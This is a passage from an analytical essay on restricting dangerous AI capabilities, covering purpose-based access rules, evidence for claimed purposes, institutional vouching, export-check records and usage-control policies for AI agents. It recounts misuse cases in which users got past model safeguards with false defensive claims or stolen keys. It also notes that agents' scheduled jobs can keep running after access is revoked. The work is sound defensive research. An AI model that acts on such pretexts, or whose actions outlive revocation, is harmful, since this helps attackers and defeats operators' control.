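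The rule requires the network to act as if it didn't have the prohibited information, which Tschantz and colleagues call "simulated ignorance". Formally, they use a version of the decision process in which the planner can't observe the state directly, and they treat any two observations as identical if they differ only in that information.

Compliance can be defined in two ways. The *cognitive* definition requires the network to have planned without the information, while the *behaviourist* definition requires only that its actions match those of a network that did. An auditor can test only the behaviourist definition, because the network might have shown the compromise advertisement for another reason, such as a larger commission.

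The behaviourist definition also has a loophole. If two versions of the compromise advertisement were equally good, the network could show one to women and the other to men. It would be using gender, but each choice would pass the test. An auditor could catch this by comparing the advertisements shown to many visitors. This kind of check is much easier to do on an advertising network than on a hospital team that finds a few serious flaws a year.

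The extension would suit a rule that lets the hospital use its knowledge of a flaw in its booking software to make repairs but not to bargain with the vendor. The hospital would have to negotiate as if it didn't know about the flaw. An auditor might notice if the hospital suddenly demanded half its money back, but a request for a 5% discount would look ordinary.

To enforce an "only for" rule on information, an auditor may also have to consider every other purpose the person could have had. In healthcare, there might be few enough purposes to check, such as treatment, billing, research and training, but somebody could use an unpatched flaw for many more.

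### Purposes as workflows

The planning account works best after the event, whereas a decision point has to answer before the engineer gets the exploit. De Masellis and colleagues provide a method for doing this by defining each purpose as a *workflow*, a set of tasks with rules about their order. They write these rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Part of the hospital's defence workflow might be:

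    (NOT demonstrate) UNTIL approve
    EVENTUALLY repair

The engineer can't demonstrate a flaw until somebody approves the demonstration, and the work must end in a repair. The workflow can also include *separation of duty*, which requires different people to do certain tasks. For example, the engineer might not be allowed to approve their own demonstration.

The system grants a request only if the user has the necessary rights and the workflow can still finish. This lets it detect some problems early. If the workflow needs two authorised engineers and the hospital has only one, the system refuses the first request instead of letting the engineer start work that nobody can complete.

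This check can take a lot of computation. The structure that the system builds from the rules can grow exponentially with the number of temporal terms. The system also has to recheck at each request whether some assignment of people to tasks would let the workflow finish.

A hospital can read and dispute a workflow, whereas few hospitals could say whether a repair deserves a 6 or a 10. But somebody still has to decide which workflows count as defence. Tschantz and colleagues criticise earlier workflow methods for leaving this decision to intuition, and suggest using their algorithm to choose the workflows.

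A workflow also can't make the engineer complete the repair. The system grants the demonstration because a repair is still possible, but an engineer who wants only the exploit can stop after receiving it. The developer could at least refuse further requests until the hospital reports the repair.

### Contextual integrity

*Contextual integrity* is a theory of privacy based on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. A patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in formal logic.

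A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it may be shared. A norm can also refer to past and future actions. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a set of slides on this work, gives the example of a US law that requires financial institutions to notify customers if they share private information with unaffiliated companies. The notice can come before or after the sharing, so a rule based only on past events would wrongly forbid some lawful sharing.

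The theory concerns personal information, but its form would also suit security findings well. A norm could let the hospital's team send details of an unpatched flaw to the software's vendor in confidence, but forbid sending them to a journalist before a patch is available. Such a norm covers onward sharing, which an access decision does not, and it doesn't require the auditor to guess anyone's motive.

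It does less to stop the engineer who secretly plans an attack. That engineer doesn't have to share the exploit with anyone, so the only flow of information is from the developer's model to the engineer. Whether that flow is appropriate depends on what the engineer intends to do with the exploit, which is the original question.

*Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) proposes gathering the norms from the public and translating them into rules a computer can check. This makes sense for familiar settings such as schools and clinics, where most people have some idea of what is normal. But few people have settled expectations about who should receive an AI-written exploit, and what people expect will probably change as the models do.

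*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes that an AI agent should judge from context whether disclosing something is appropriate, instead of relying only on fixed rules. Such an agent could handle cases that no written rule covers, but much of the context would still come from the person asking.

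## Checking whether a claimed purpose is true

A developer that defines defensive work precisely can still admit someone who lies about doing it. To tell whether a claim is true, the developer needs evidence that is easy for an honest applicant to produce but hard for a dishonest one. The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What it costs | What it shows | What it misses |
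|---|---|---|---|
| A typed statement | Seconds | What the user is willing to claim | Any lie |
| A project description that somebody reviews | A reviewer's time, and a wait for the applicant | The plan makes sense and fits the applicant's background | A well-prepared lie, or a later change of plan |
| An institution that vouches for the user | Staff time, and the exclusion of people who have no institution | Somebody with something to lose believes the claim | Front organisations, and institutions that share the bad purpose |
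| Proof of authority over the system or material | Minutes for a website, a formal registration for a dangerous pathogen | The user may work on this target | Use of the results somewhere else |
| Behaviour that fits the claim | Constant monitoring and stored records | The work so far resembles the work described | Slow, careful misuse, and anything done off the service |
| An inspection afterwards | A visit or audit for each case | What became of the goods or results | Every case nobody inspects, and harm already done |

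### Claims that nobody checks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms carrying out defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

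The false claim worked long enough for the campaign to start. Anthropic eventually noticed the operation because it went on for so long, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. A developer that had asked for evidence of the security firm, or of the targets' permission, might have stopped the group sooner.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which involve false claims. For example, a user in China who was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector.

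Asking users to state a purpose is still useful because it gives the developer something to compare with their later behaviour, and a false statement is a clear reason to end the contract. But if a model relaxes its safeguards because of an unsupported statement, anyone who lies gets the same access as an honest user.

### Project descriptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a Google DeepMind plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They propose restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses, which would leave an attacker fewer ways to reach the capability. They also suggest restricting users who often set off safety monitors.

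Vetting the use as well as the user makes sense, because a trustworthy virologist can still propose an experiment that nobody should do. This requires someone to read a description of the work and ask questions about it. A reviewer might ask the hospital team which systems it will test first, who will repair them, and why the ordinary model isn't good enough. A dishonest applicant has to invent answers that an honest team should already know, and the reviewer can check some of the details.

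However, AI models have made convincing descriptions much easier to produce. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, somebody used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for poxvirus research, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. A polished proposal is now much weaker evidence than it used to be that the applicant has spent time on the subject and knows something about it.

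Genuine credentials can also mislead a reviewer. One criminal claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Those rewards would have looked like a good record to a reviewer who asked for evidence of responsible security work.

Some of the hardest cases for a reviewer involve real scientists. Anthropic describes a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work, but the planned site was a military research institute. In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, and it doesn't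 claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

Scientists who apply for access may not know the real purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and would have sincerely stated that purpose on an application form.

A developer needs a way to estimate how many false applications its reviewers approve, because applicants who lie successfully won't report it. Shah and colleagues recommend testing safeguards with mock attackers who get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because real attackers may try harder than the mock ones. A developer could test its reviewers in the same way, by asking outsiders to submit invented projects.

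### Institutions that vouch for their staff

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose that research institutions vouch for the people who use biological AI tools. Screening software can recognise a design that resembles a known pathogen, but it can't reliably predict whether a new protein will be dangerous. They therefore want developers to ask whether they trust the user as well as whether the output looks harmful. Banks already work this way under "know your customer" rules, which require them to verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

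The framework has three layers:

1. **Vouching.** A researcher applies through their university, company, hospital or government laboratory. The institution confirms the person's identity and role, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate, and checks that the person isn't on a government exclusion list. The developer keeps a list of institutions whose approval it accepts.
2. **Output screening.** Software compares the model's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a match doesn't fit the declared use, the developer can hold the output until somebody has reviewed it.
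3. **Behaviour over time.** The developer adds up warning signs from each user's activity. When they pass a threshold, a person reviews the account before the developer suspends it.

The declared purpose matters most in the second layer. A researcher developing an influenza vaccine will naturally produce designs that resemble viral proteins, so a review would let the work continue. The same designs from someone who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes would prompt closer investigation.

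Developers would accept an institution's word more readily if it had a biosafety committee, a good compliance record or federally funded research under established oversight. They would demand more for riskier models. An institution could also sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar, and take responsibility for that person's conduct. If an institution repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tools, all its researchers could lose access. Developers would share their exclusion lists so that somebody one company had banned couldn't move to another.

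The US already has a similar arrangement for dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which pathogens and toxins to regulate and which people to bar, while registered institutions control access day to day. Feldman and colleagues argue that AI developers could adopt their framework immediately through their terms of service, without a new law.

The penalties are the strongest part of the proposal. A university has more to lose than a single researcher, so its approval is better evidence. But severe penalties also give the university a reason to hide what it finds. If reporting one scientist could make 500 colleagues lose their access, an administrator might prefer to deal with the matter quietly. Developers could reduce this temptation by punishing concealment much more heavily than misuse that the university reports promptly.

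Shared exclusion lists also make mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly listed scientist would lose access everywhere. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each developer, but both seem too important to leave open. They see little reason for people without an institution to use the most powerful tools on their own. The virologist at a new institute in Malawi would probably have to find a sponsor at an older institute.

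Feldman and colleagues propose the framework without testing it, and acknowledge that nobody has tuned its thresholds. It can't control models that people run on their own computers, and it would struggle to catch an insider who misuses a tool slowly. States could also set up front institutions to gain access, although Feldman and colleagues point out that banks have found ways to detect criminals behind complicated ownership structures.

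A state may not need a front organization to get access. Anthropic's 2026 cases include scientists at state-associated laboratories and a bird flu researcher whom Anthropic describes as working "in a credible institutional context". Their institutions might well have vouched for them. An institution's approval shows that it supports the work, but that gives little assurance if the institution's own aims are harmful.

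### Proof of authority

The developer can directly test one part of the hospital team's claim, which is that the team controls the systems it wants to examine. The developer can send the team a random code to put on the appointment-booking server. If the code appears there, somebody with control of the server has cooperated. Companies that issue security certificates for websites use the same method, and it takes a few minutes.

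This is good evidence of control but not of permission, because an intruder who has broken into the server could also put the code there. If the hospital rents the server, the developer would need a contract or a letter from the owner as well.

A more serious problem is that people can use flaws found on one system against another. An attacker could install the same booking software on their own computer, prove that they control it, and look for flaws that also exist in the hospital's copy. Proof of authority therefore works best when the AI model carries out the test itself, because the developer can then limit the test to the approved server. This proof offers much less protection if the model gives the user a working exploit.

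Similarly, in biology, a laboratory's registration to hold a dangerous pathogen shows that the laboratory is allowed to have it and that the government has assessed the people with access to it. But a registered scientist can still send a design produced by a model to someone who isn't registered.

### Behaviour that fits the claim

An account can pass every check at approval and later be stolen. In the cases Anthropic published in 2026, one hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, and its activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. The owners' identities and institutions were genuine, so only a change in how the accounts were used could have revealed the theft.

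Watching an account over time can also expose a lie that no single request would reveal. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers of German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and claimed that the customer wanted them for civilian biomedical work. The claim was believable on its own, and the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier lists looked ordinary. But the same user had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

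A more careful user would have kept the briefings out of the account. Monitoring is therefore better at catching people who reveal their real plans to the model than people who hide them from it. It also depends on stored records. One platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models used a service with no data retention, which hid the content of their requests.

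Behaviour can also clear people whose affiliations look suspicious. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone with such an affiliation would have stopped far more harmless work than dangerous work.

### What export inspections find

Export controls have the longest record of checking afterwards whether claimed purposes were true. The US Commerce Department restricts exports of dual-use goods, and its officers visit some foreign buyers to see whether they still have the goods and are using them as promised. Officers rate each of these *end-use checks* favourable, unfavourable (they found signs of a breach) or unverified (they couldn't complete the check).

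The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the scheme, completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them took place before the bureau decided on a licence, and the other 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited roughly one buyer in advance for every 565 applications.

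Two 2026 audits by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined this work in detail. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* covers China and Hong Kong, and *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* covers Russia and Belarus. The State Department runs a separate scheme, Blue Lantern, for arms exports. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised Blue Lantern's results for fiscal 2025, and the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported those for 2022.

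| Checks | Fiscal years | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use goods, Russia and Belarus | 2022–2023 | 676 | 38 unfavourable, 94 unverified |
| Dual-use goods, China and Hong Kong | 2020–2024 | 642, from about 9.35 million exports | 99 left open, of which 23 never took place |
| Arms, all countries | 2022 | 226 closed | 67 unfavourable (30%) |
| Arms, all countries | 2025 | Over 350 closed | 27% unfavourable |

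An unfavourable result doesn't prove misuse. Officials documented no goods going to the wrong user in the 67 unfavourable arms checks in 2022, although they identified three unauthorised transfers. In 2025 the most common cause was a refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 cases. In nine cases, officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed. The rates of unfavourable results don't apply to exports as a whole, because officials choose many of the cases for being risky.

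The main weakness is that the bureau checks so few exports. For China and Hong Kong, it selected about one export in 14,600. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that checking so small a share gives no assurance of reducing the threat. Staff also chose cases inconsistently. One staff member searched the previous 12 months of transactions, while another went back up to five years.

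Even when officers found a problem, the bureau didn't always act on it, which gave buyers less reason to fear the consequences of lying. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks on Russia and Belarus produced no investigative lead. The bureau never added 15 of the 94 unverified cases to its watch list, and it added another 23 over a year late. Managers learned of the 99 open checks on China and Hong Kong only when the auditors told them.

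Governments also break their promises. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, states that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign partners might have violated terms on the purpose, transfer or security of American arms.

An AI developer could inspect a much larger share of its customers' work, because it can keep records of every request and doesn't have to send an officer abroad to read them. It could ask the hospital for evidence that each reported flaw was repaired, or for the message reporting the flaw to the vendor. If it audited 5% of projects at random, a customer with ten projects would have about a 40% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Audits would still miss an exploit that the customer had copied and used elsewhere.

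### Customer screening at DNA companies

Companies that make DNA to order can check a claim before they ship. US guidance from 2024 sets out requirements for them to compare orders with databases of sequences of concern and to verify who the customer is. Feldman and colleagues describe their framework as applying the same idea one step earlier, when a scientist uses AI to design the sequence.

A DNA synthesis company can check a customer's claimed purpose more easily than an export officer can, because the order contains the sequence the customer wants. If a customer who claims to work on crop genetics orders part of a human virus, the company can see the mismatch and ask about it. An export officer usually arrives after the buyer has had the goods for some time and has to work out what happened to them.

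DNA screening has gaps as well. A comparison with known sequences can miss a new design, and customers can order from companies abroad. Feldman and colleagues present the scheme as a precedent but give no figures for how many customers it has turned away, so the scheme is weaker evidence than the export record about how often checks find a problem. It does show that a seller can make verification part of an ordinary purchase.

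### How many dishonest applicants get through

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted capability, 100 of them are dishonest, and a check passes 95% of the honest applicants and 20% of the dishonest ones.

    honest users admitted    = 0.95 × 9,900 = 9,405
    dishonest users admitted = 0.20 × 100   = 20
    all users admitted       = 9,425

About 0.2% of the admitted users are dishonest. The check stopped 80 dishonest people and turned away 495 honest ones, about six for each dishonest one.

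Now suppose that dishonest applicants learn what reviewers look for, and 80% of them pass. Of the 9,485 users the developer approves, 80 are dishonest, or about 0.8%. The developer still turns away 495 honest people but stops only 20 dishonest ones, about 25 to 1. It might not notice the change, because total approvals have risen by less than 1%.

A second check might help. If it had the same pass rates as the first and made independent mistakes, only four dishonest applicants would pass both, though the two checks together would reject 965 honest people. But independence is an optimistic assumption, since a second reviewer who reads the same forged letter as the first adds very little. It would be better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an institution's approval and proof of control over the server.

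Even a 0.2% share of dishonest users can matter a great deal, because one user can cause a lot of harm. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report, working alone, gained access to at least 14 of 42 target organisations. If each of the 20 dishonest users did as much, they would gain access to at least 280 organisations, and a report that 99.8% of users were honest would not show that harm.

In computer security, the 9,405 honest users might fix enough flaws to outweigh the damage done by a few wrongly admitted malicious users, so a developer could reasonably accept those errors. But for a capability that could help start a pandemic, one such error might do more harm than all the honest users could offset.

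### The privacy cost

Stronger evidence usually requires applicants to reveal more about themselves. By the time the hospital team has access, the developer may hold identity documents for the team's engineers, a list of the hospital's systems and a record of the flaws in them. These records would be very useful to a thief. Scientists may also have to disclose unpublished research plans.

Identity checks also give criminals something to steal. Anthropic describes a group that sent victims to fake verification sites. The victims completed a genuine identity check, while the group captured their documents and the verified session. As more services ask for identity checks, people will probably become less suspicious of fake ones.

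*Privacy-preserving credentials* are a partial answer. They let a person prove one fact without revealing others. A simple version works like this:

1. The hospital records several facts about an engineer, such as their name, job and date of birth. It combines each fact with a long random number and calculates a *hash*, a short code from which nobody can practically work out the fact.
2. The hospital signs the list of hashes and gives the engineer the list, the facts and the random numbers.
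3. The engineer sends the developer the signed list and reveals one fact, "member of the security team", with its random number.
4. The developer recalculates the hash, finds it on the list and checks the hospital's signature.

The developer learns the engineer's job but not their name. But the signed list is the same each time, so two developers could compare their records and see that they had dealt with the same person. More advanced credentials prevent this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the engineer prove that they hold a valid signature without showing it.

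These credentials can prove the same attributes as ordinary documents, so proving purpose with them is just as hard. Complete anonymity would also make it much harder to use behaviour as evidence, because the developer couldn't tell whether ten worrying requests came from one person or ten.

A reasonable compromise is to give each engineer a different fixed pseudonym for each developer. A developer could then monitor and block the pseudonym but couldn't match it with one used at another company. Developers therefore couldn't share exclusion lists unless the hospital could reveal an engineer's identity after serious misuse. That exception would require someone to decide what counts as serious.

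The engineers' requests would probably still identify the hospital, since they would describe its systems. The credential would at least keep the engineers' passports out of the developer's files.

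## Duties and checks that continue after access is granted

A developer may vet an applicant carefully and still need to stop the applicant's work later. A hospital's contract may end, a thief may take over an engineer's account, or a team may stop reporting the flaws it finds. Attribute rules can't interrupt work that has already started.

*Usage control* (UCON) keeps checking whether the rules are met for as long as access lasts. Park and Sandhu published the best-known version in 2004, when companies were trying to control what customers did with downloaded music and books. One of their examples is a free internet service that cuts off users who close its advertisement window. A developer could similarly make the hospital's access depend on continued logging.

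### Authorisations, obligations and conditions

A usage control policy can contain three kinds of test:

- *Authorisations* test attributes of the user and the resource, such as whether the hospital has a contract.
- *Obligations* check that somebody has done something, though not necessarily the person who wants access. In one medical example, a doctor may operate only if the patient has agreed to a consent form.
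- *Conditions* test facts about the setting that don't depend on the user or the resource, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

A requirement can often be expressed in more than one way, as an authorisation, an obligation or a condition. Park and Sandhu use all three for the rule that a junior doctor may operate only when a senior doctor is present.

Two properties set the model apart from older ones. *Continuity* means the system can check the rules both before and during use, and can withdraw access when a check fails. *Mutability* means use can change the attributes that the rules depend on. For instance, a customer's prepaid balance falls when they open a book. Only an administrator can change an immutable attribute, such as a job title.

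Each variant of the model has a short name. The name starts with "pre" if the test happens before use, or "on" if it happens during use. The next letter is A for authorisations, B for obligations or C for conditions. The final number shows when attributes change: 0 for never, 1 for before use, 2 for during use and 3 for afterwards. The prepaid book is preA1, because the system checks the balance and reduces it before the customer starts reading.

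| Test | 0 (never) | 1 (before) | 2 (during) | 3 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preA, preB | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| onA, onB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| preC, onC | Yes | No | No | No |

This gives 16 basic variants, which a policy can combine. When all the tests come before use, Park and Sandhu leave out updates during use, because the system could just as well make them when use ends. By definition, conditions never change attributes.

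### The hospital team's complete policy

In the policy below, s is the engineer or an agent acting for the engineer, o is the flaw-finding ability, and h is the hospital's account with the developer. The letters on the right show the kind of test.

    allowed(s, o, use) ⇒
        team(s) = "hospital security"             A
        AND contract(h) = "in force"              A
        AND investigation(h) = "none"             A
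        AND used(h) < 200                         A
        AND purpose(s) = "own systems"            A
        AND target(s) ∈ register(h)               A
        AND logging is on                         B
        AND the target's manager has agreed       B
        AND every report now due has arrived      B
        AND no government order blocks access     C

    stopped(s, o, use) ⇐
        team(s) ≠ "hospital security"             A
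        OR contract(h) ≠ "in force"               A
        OR investigation(h) = "open"              A
        OR used(h) ≥ 200                          A
        OR target(s) ∉ register(h)                A
        OR logging is off                         B
        OR a government order blocks access       C

    during use: add 1 to used(h) after each restricted answer
    after use:  add each new flaw to owed(h), due in 7 days

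The first arrow means "only if", so the developer can add tests without rewriting the existing ones. The second means "if", so any one of the listed events ends the session. In Park and Sandhu's notation, the policy combines preA0, preB3, preC0, onA2, onB0 and onC0.

The value used(h) is the number of restricted requests the model has answered for the whole team in the past 30 days. The system stores the date of each request, so old ones drop out of the count automatically. If the count instead reset on a fixed date, the team could make 200 requests on day 30 and another 200 on day 31.

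The duty to report flaws fits Park and Sandhu's model less easily. They call such a duty a *global obligation* and leave it outside their core model because it can't affect the request that created it. A monthly bill is one of their examples. The hospital's policy handles this by recording each flaw after a session and refusing the next session if a report is late. But a customer that never wants to use the AI model again loses nothing by ignoring the duty.

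Continuing checks can catch an agent that starts on an approved system and then moves to one not listed in the register, but they don't make the engineer's claimed purpose any more reliable.

### One session from approval to revocation

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to examine the appointment-booking system overnight. The team has already used 196 of its 200 requests. At 11 p.m. the developer learns that somebody is selling passwords from the hospital, and it opens an investigation.

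| Time | Event | State of the session | Requests used | Investigation | Reports owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent asks for access | Requesting | 196 | None | 0 |
| 10:01 | Every test succeeds, and the system permits access | Accessing | 196 | None | 0 |
| 10:20 | The model answers a restricted request | Accessing | 197 | None | 0 |
| 10:45 | The model answers another and describes a flaw | Accessing | 198 | None | 0 |
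| 11:00 | The developer opens the investigation, and the system revokes access | Revoked | 198 | Open | 0 |
| 11:01 | The system records the flaw | Revoked | 198 | Open | 1 |

The engineer has done nothing wrong, but the session can't resume. When the investigation closes, the agent has to make a new request, and the system runs all the tests again. If the hospital still hasn't reported the flaw after seven days, the system will refuse.

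The policy puts no limit on how long an investigation can last. A hospital under attack might lose its best defensive tool for weeks while it waits for an answer. The developer could add a rule that a suspension ends after, say, five days unless a reviewer renews it.

*CA-UCON*, by Almutairi and Siewe, also objects to sudden revocation, since UCON can cut off a user who has met every requirement just because the setting has changed. In their version, when a condition fails, the system first tries to adapt, for instance by offering a different resource. A failed authorisation or obligation still ends access at once. Under a government order against the newest model, the system could move the hospital's agent to an older one instead of stopping its work. The investigation would still stop the agent immediately, which seems right when the account may have been stolen.

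### The model in temporal logic

In 2005 Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, gave UCON a more precise form. They describe a session as a series of states, including the ones in the table above, and write policies in temporal logic. Two kinds of rule make the decisions:

    permit → ONCE (request AND tests before use)
    ALWAYS ((accessing AND NOT tests during use) → revoke)

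"ONCE" means at some earlier moment in the same session, so the first rule requires the tests to succeed when the request arrives, which may be some time before the system grants it. If the developer took an hour to reply and the contract ended in the meantime, this rule would still let the session start, but in the hospital's policy the second rule would end it immediately. Zhang and colleagues considered stricter versions of the first rule but chose this one, partly because granting access can itself make a test fail, as when a reader spends the last of a prepaid balance on a book.

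Six more kinds of rule cover the updates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the eight together can express any policy in the core model. They also prove that a policy with at most one rule of each kind can always be satisfied by some system, so the rules don't contradict one another.

These results provide little evidence about whether a real system will enforce the policy. The rules describe one session at a time and assume that every update takes effect instantly. They also omit duties that must be carried out after use. Zhang and colleagues expect an administrator to step in when someone fails to carry out those duties.

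### Problems in a working system

People who build usage control systems have to deal with what the formal model leaves out. In *Specifying a Usage Control System*, Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to specify exactly how one such system, UCON+, should behave. They consider the XACML standard a sufficient specification for attribute-based rules, but they found difficulties in specifying usage control because of continuous control, obligations and concurrency. The hospital's policy would involve all three.

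Continuous control requires choosing how often to check. If the system looks for an open investigation every five minutes, the agent may keep working for almost five minutes after the developer opens one. The developer could instead send a message as soon as something changes, but the agent would keep running if that message were lost. A cautious system would use both regular checks and immediate messages.

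Obligations need exact terms. If the logging service fails for two seconds, the policy as written ends every session at the hospital, even though nobody there has switched logging off. A one-minute grace period would avoid this, but it would also give an attacker a minute without logs. The developer also has to decide what counts as proof that a report has arrived.

Concurrency means that several sessions run at once. Suppose the team has used 199 requests, and two of its agents each send another at the same time. Both sessions read a count of 199, both get an answer, and the count rises to 201. With 20 agents, it could reach 219.

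*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends checking the allowance and reserving part of it in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If two agents then compete for the last request, only the first gets it. If the connection fails before an answer arrives, the system should keep the request reserved until it finds out whether the model answered.

Ordinary software gives each request an identifier and reuses it for retries. An AI agent may reword the request or split it in two when it retries, so the system may not recognise the repeat and may count the request twice.

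Partly because of such problems, a developer can't buy a standard product. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) says that industry has not widely adopted UCON because it has no established standard for writing or implementing policies. Individual parts, such as request limits and logging, are common, though.

### Usage control for AI agents

AI agents have revived interest in usage control (UCON) because they work for long periods, during which their circumstances change. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call UCON the closest ancestor of their own model. They argue that it did not account for users that choose their own operations or for effects that occur in other people's systems. They therefore want permission to cover effects, such as the data an agent discloses or the money it spends, instead of the tools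 it may call. They have not yet measured how their model performs in use.

For the hospital, this would mean approving "examine the booking system and change nothing" instead of "use the scanning tool". The first is closer to what the hospital wants, because one scanning tool might only read a system while another might crash it. But somebody has to describe every tool's effects correctly and update the description when the tool changes.

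*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) extends continuous checking to the evidence behind an approval. An agent may have passed its safety tests under assumptions that no longer hold, even if nobody has changed the agent or the policy. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 of its authority. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because it was approved under the old version.

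The same method would suit a scan that the hospital schedules on Monday for Friday night. If the developer narrowed the hospital's access on Wednesday, the scan would carry an old version number and need new approval. Shajari has tested the method only in a simulated trading system.

### Duties the developer can and can't observe

A usage control system can enforce a duty only if it can tell whether somebody has performed it. The hospital's duties differ a great deal in this respect:

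| Duty | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|
| Stay within 200 requests | All of it, because the developer keeps the count |
| Leave logging on | All of it, because logging runs on the developer's service |
| Report flaws to the vendor | Reports of flaws the model described, if the vendor confirms them |
| Repair the flaws | The result, if the hospital lets the model test the system again |
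| Delete exploits after the repair | Nothing |
| Use the results only for repair | Nothing, unless misuse involves the same service |

It is easy to write a duty into a policy even when no one can observe whether it is followed, and this can make the policy look stronger than it is. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) describes a system whose policy language can express an instruction such as "Delete after 24 hours", but which can't directly monitor whether the recipient complies. The recipient doesn't see the policy either, so an honest user might break it without knowing. Shajari likewise warns that encoding a requirement doesn't guarantee protection if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it.

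A developer can sometimes replace a duty it cannot observe with one it can. For example, it can require a new test of the repaired system instead of asking the hospital to promise a repair. It can also run an exploit on its own computers and tell the team only whether the attack worked, so that the team has no exploit to delete. The engineers would lose some detail that might help them with the repair.

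Logging also creates duties for the developer. Park and Sandhu treat a usage log as a new protected object, in which the person it describes may have rights. A log of the hospital's use would list the hospital's unrepaired flaws, so the hospital might reasonably require the developer to delete it after 30 days. The hospital would then have the same problem as the developer, because it couldn't check whether the developer had deleted the log.

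### What revocation can stop

Revocation at 11 p.m. prevents the agent from getting more answers, but the engineer already has the one from 10:45. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that withdrawing access can't recall information that somebody has received. The effect of revocation depends on how far each piece of work has gone:

| Stage of the work | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|
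| The agent hasn't asked yet | The system refuses the request |
| The request is waiting in a queue | The system can reject it, if it checks again before starting |
| The model is writing an answer | The system can stop it, but the user keeps any text already sent |
| The user has the answer | None |

Operators can easily overlook work that an agent has already queued. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that an agent can leave scheduled jobs, delegated credentials and messages on other companies' systems. A job there may keep running after the operator has cancelled the task, revoked its password and seen the program close. In their tests, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing the authority centrally stopped an action that the agent had already scheduled. The action failed only when the service due to carry it out had also been told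 to reject the old authority.

The service has to check an agent's authority again when an action takes effect, rather than rely on the agent's own checks. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that notices and status checks helped agents follow the rules, but that a revocation can arrive after an agent's last check.

Revocation always comes after some answers have gone out, so the size of the allowance matters. Suppose a thief takes over an account with an unused allowance and gets one restricted answer a minute, and the developer takes six hours to notice. Without a limit, the thief would get 360 answers. The hospital's allowance of 200 answers over 30 days would stop the thief at 200, and an extra limit of 20 a day would stop the thief at 20. The 30-day allowance averages fewer than seven answers a day, so the daily limit would rarely affect the team.

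A stolen exploit can't be recalled, but a patch can partly limit the harm, and the developer can use the record of flaws due to be reported to decide which vendors to warn first. A dangerous biological virus design may have no such remedy, so the developer has much more reason to prevent the model from providing it than to rely on revoking access afterward.

### Control after the answer leaves

*Distributed usage control* tries to continue enforcing rules on the recipient's own computer. One method is a *sticky policy*, which travels with the data. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* suggests using sticky policies to tell recipients what they must do.

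For the hospital, it might work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the flaw report and attaches a policy, such as "open only on the security team's computers, for seven days".
2. An engineer opens the report in a special viewer, which sends the developer evidence that nobody has tampered with it.
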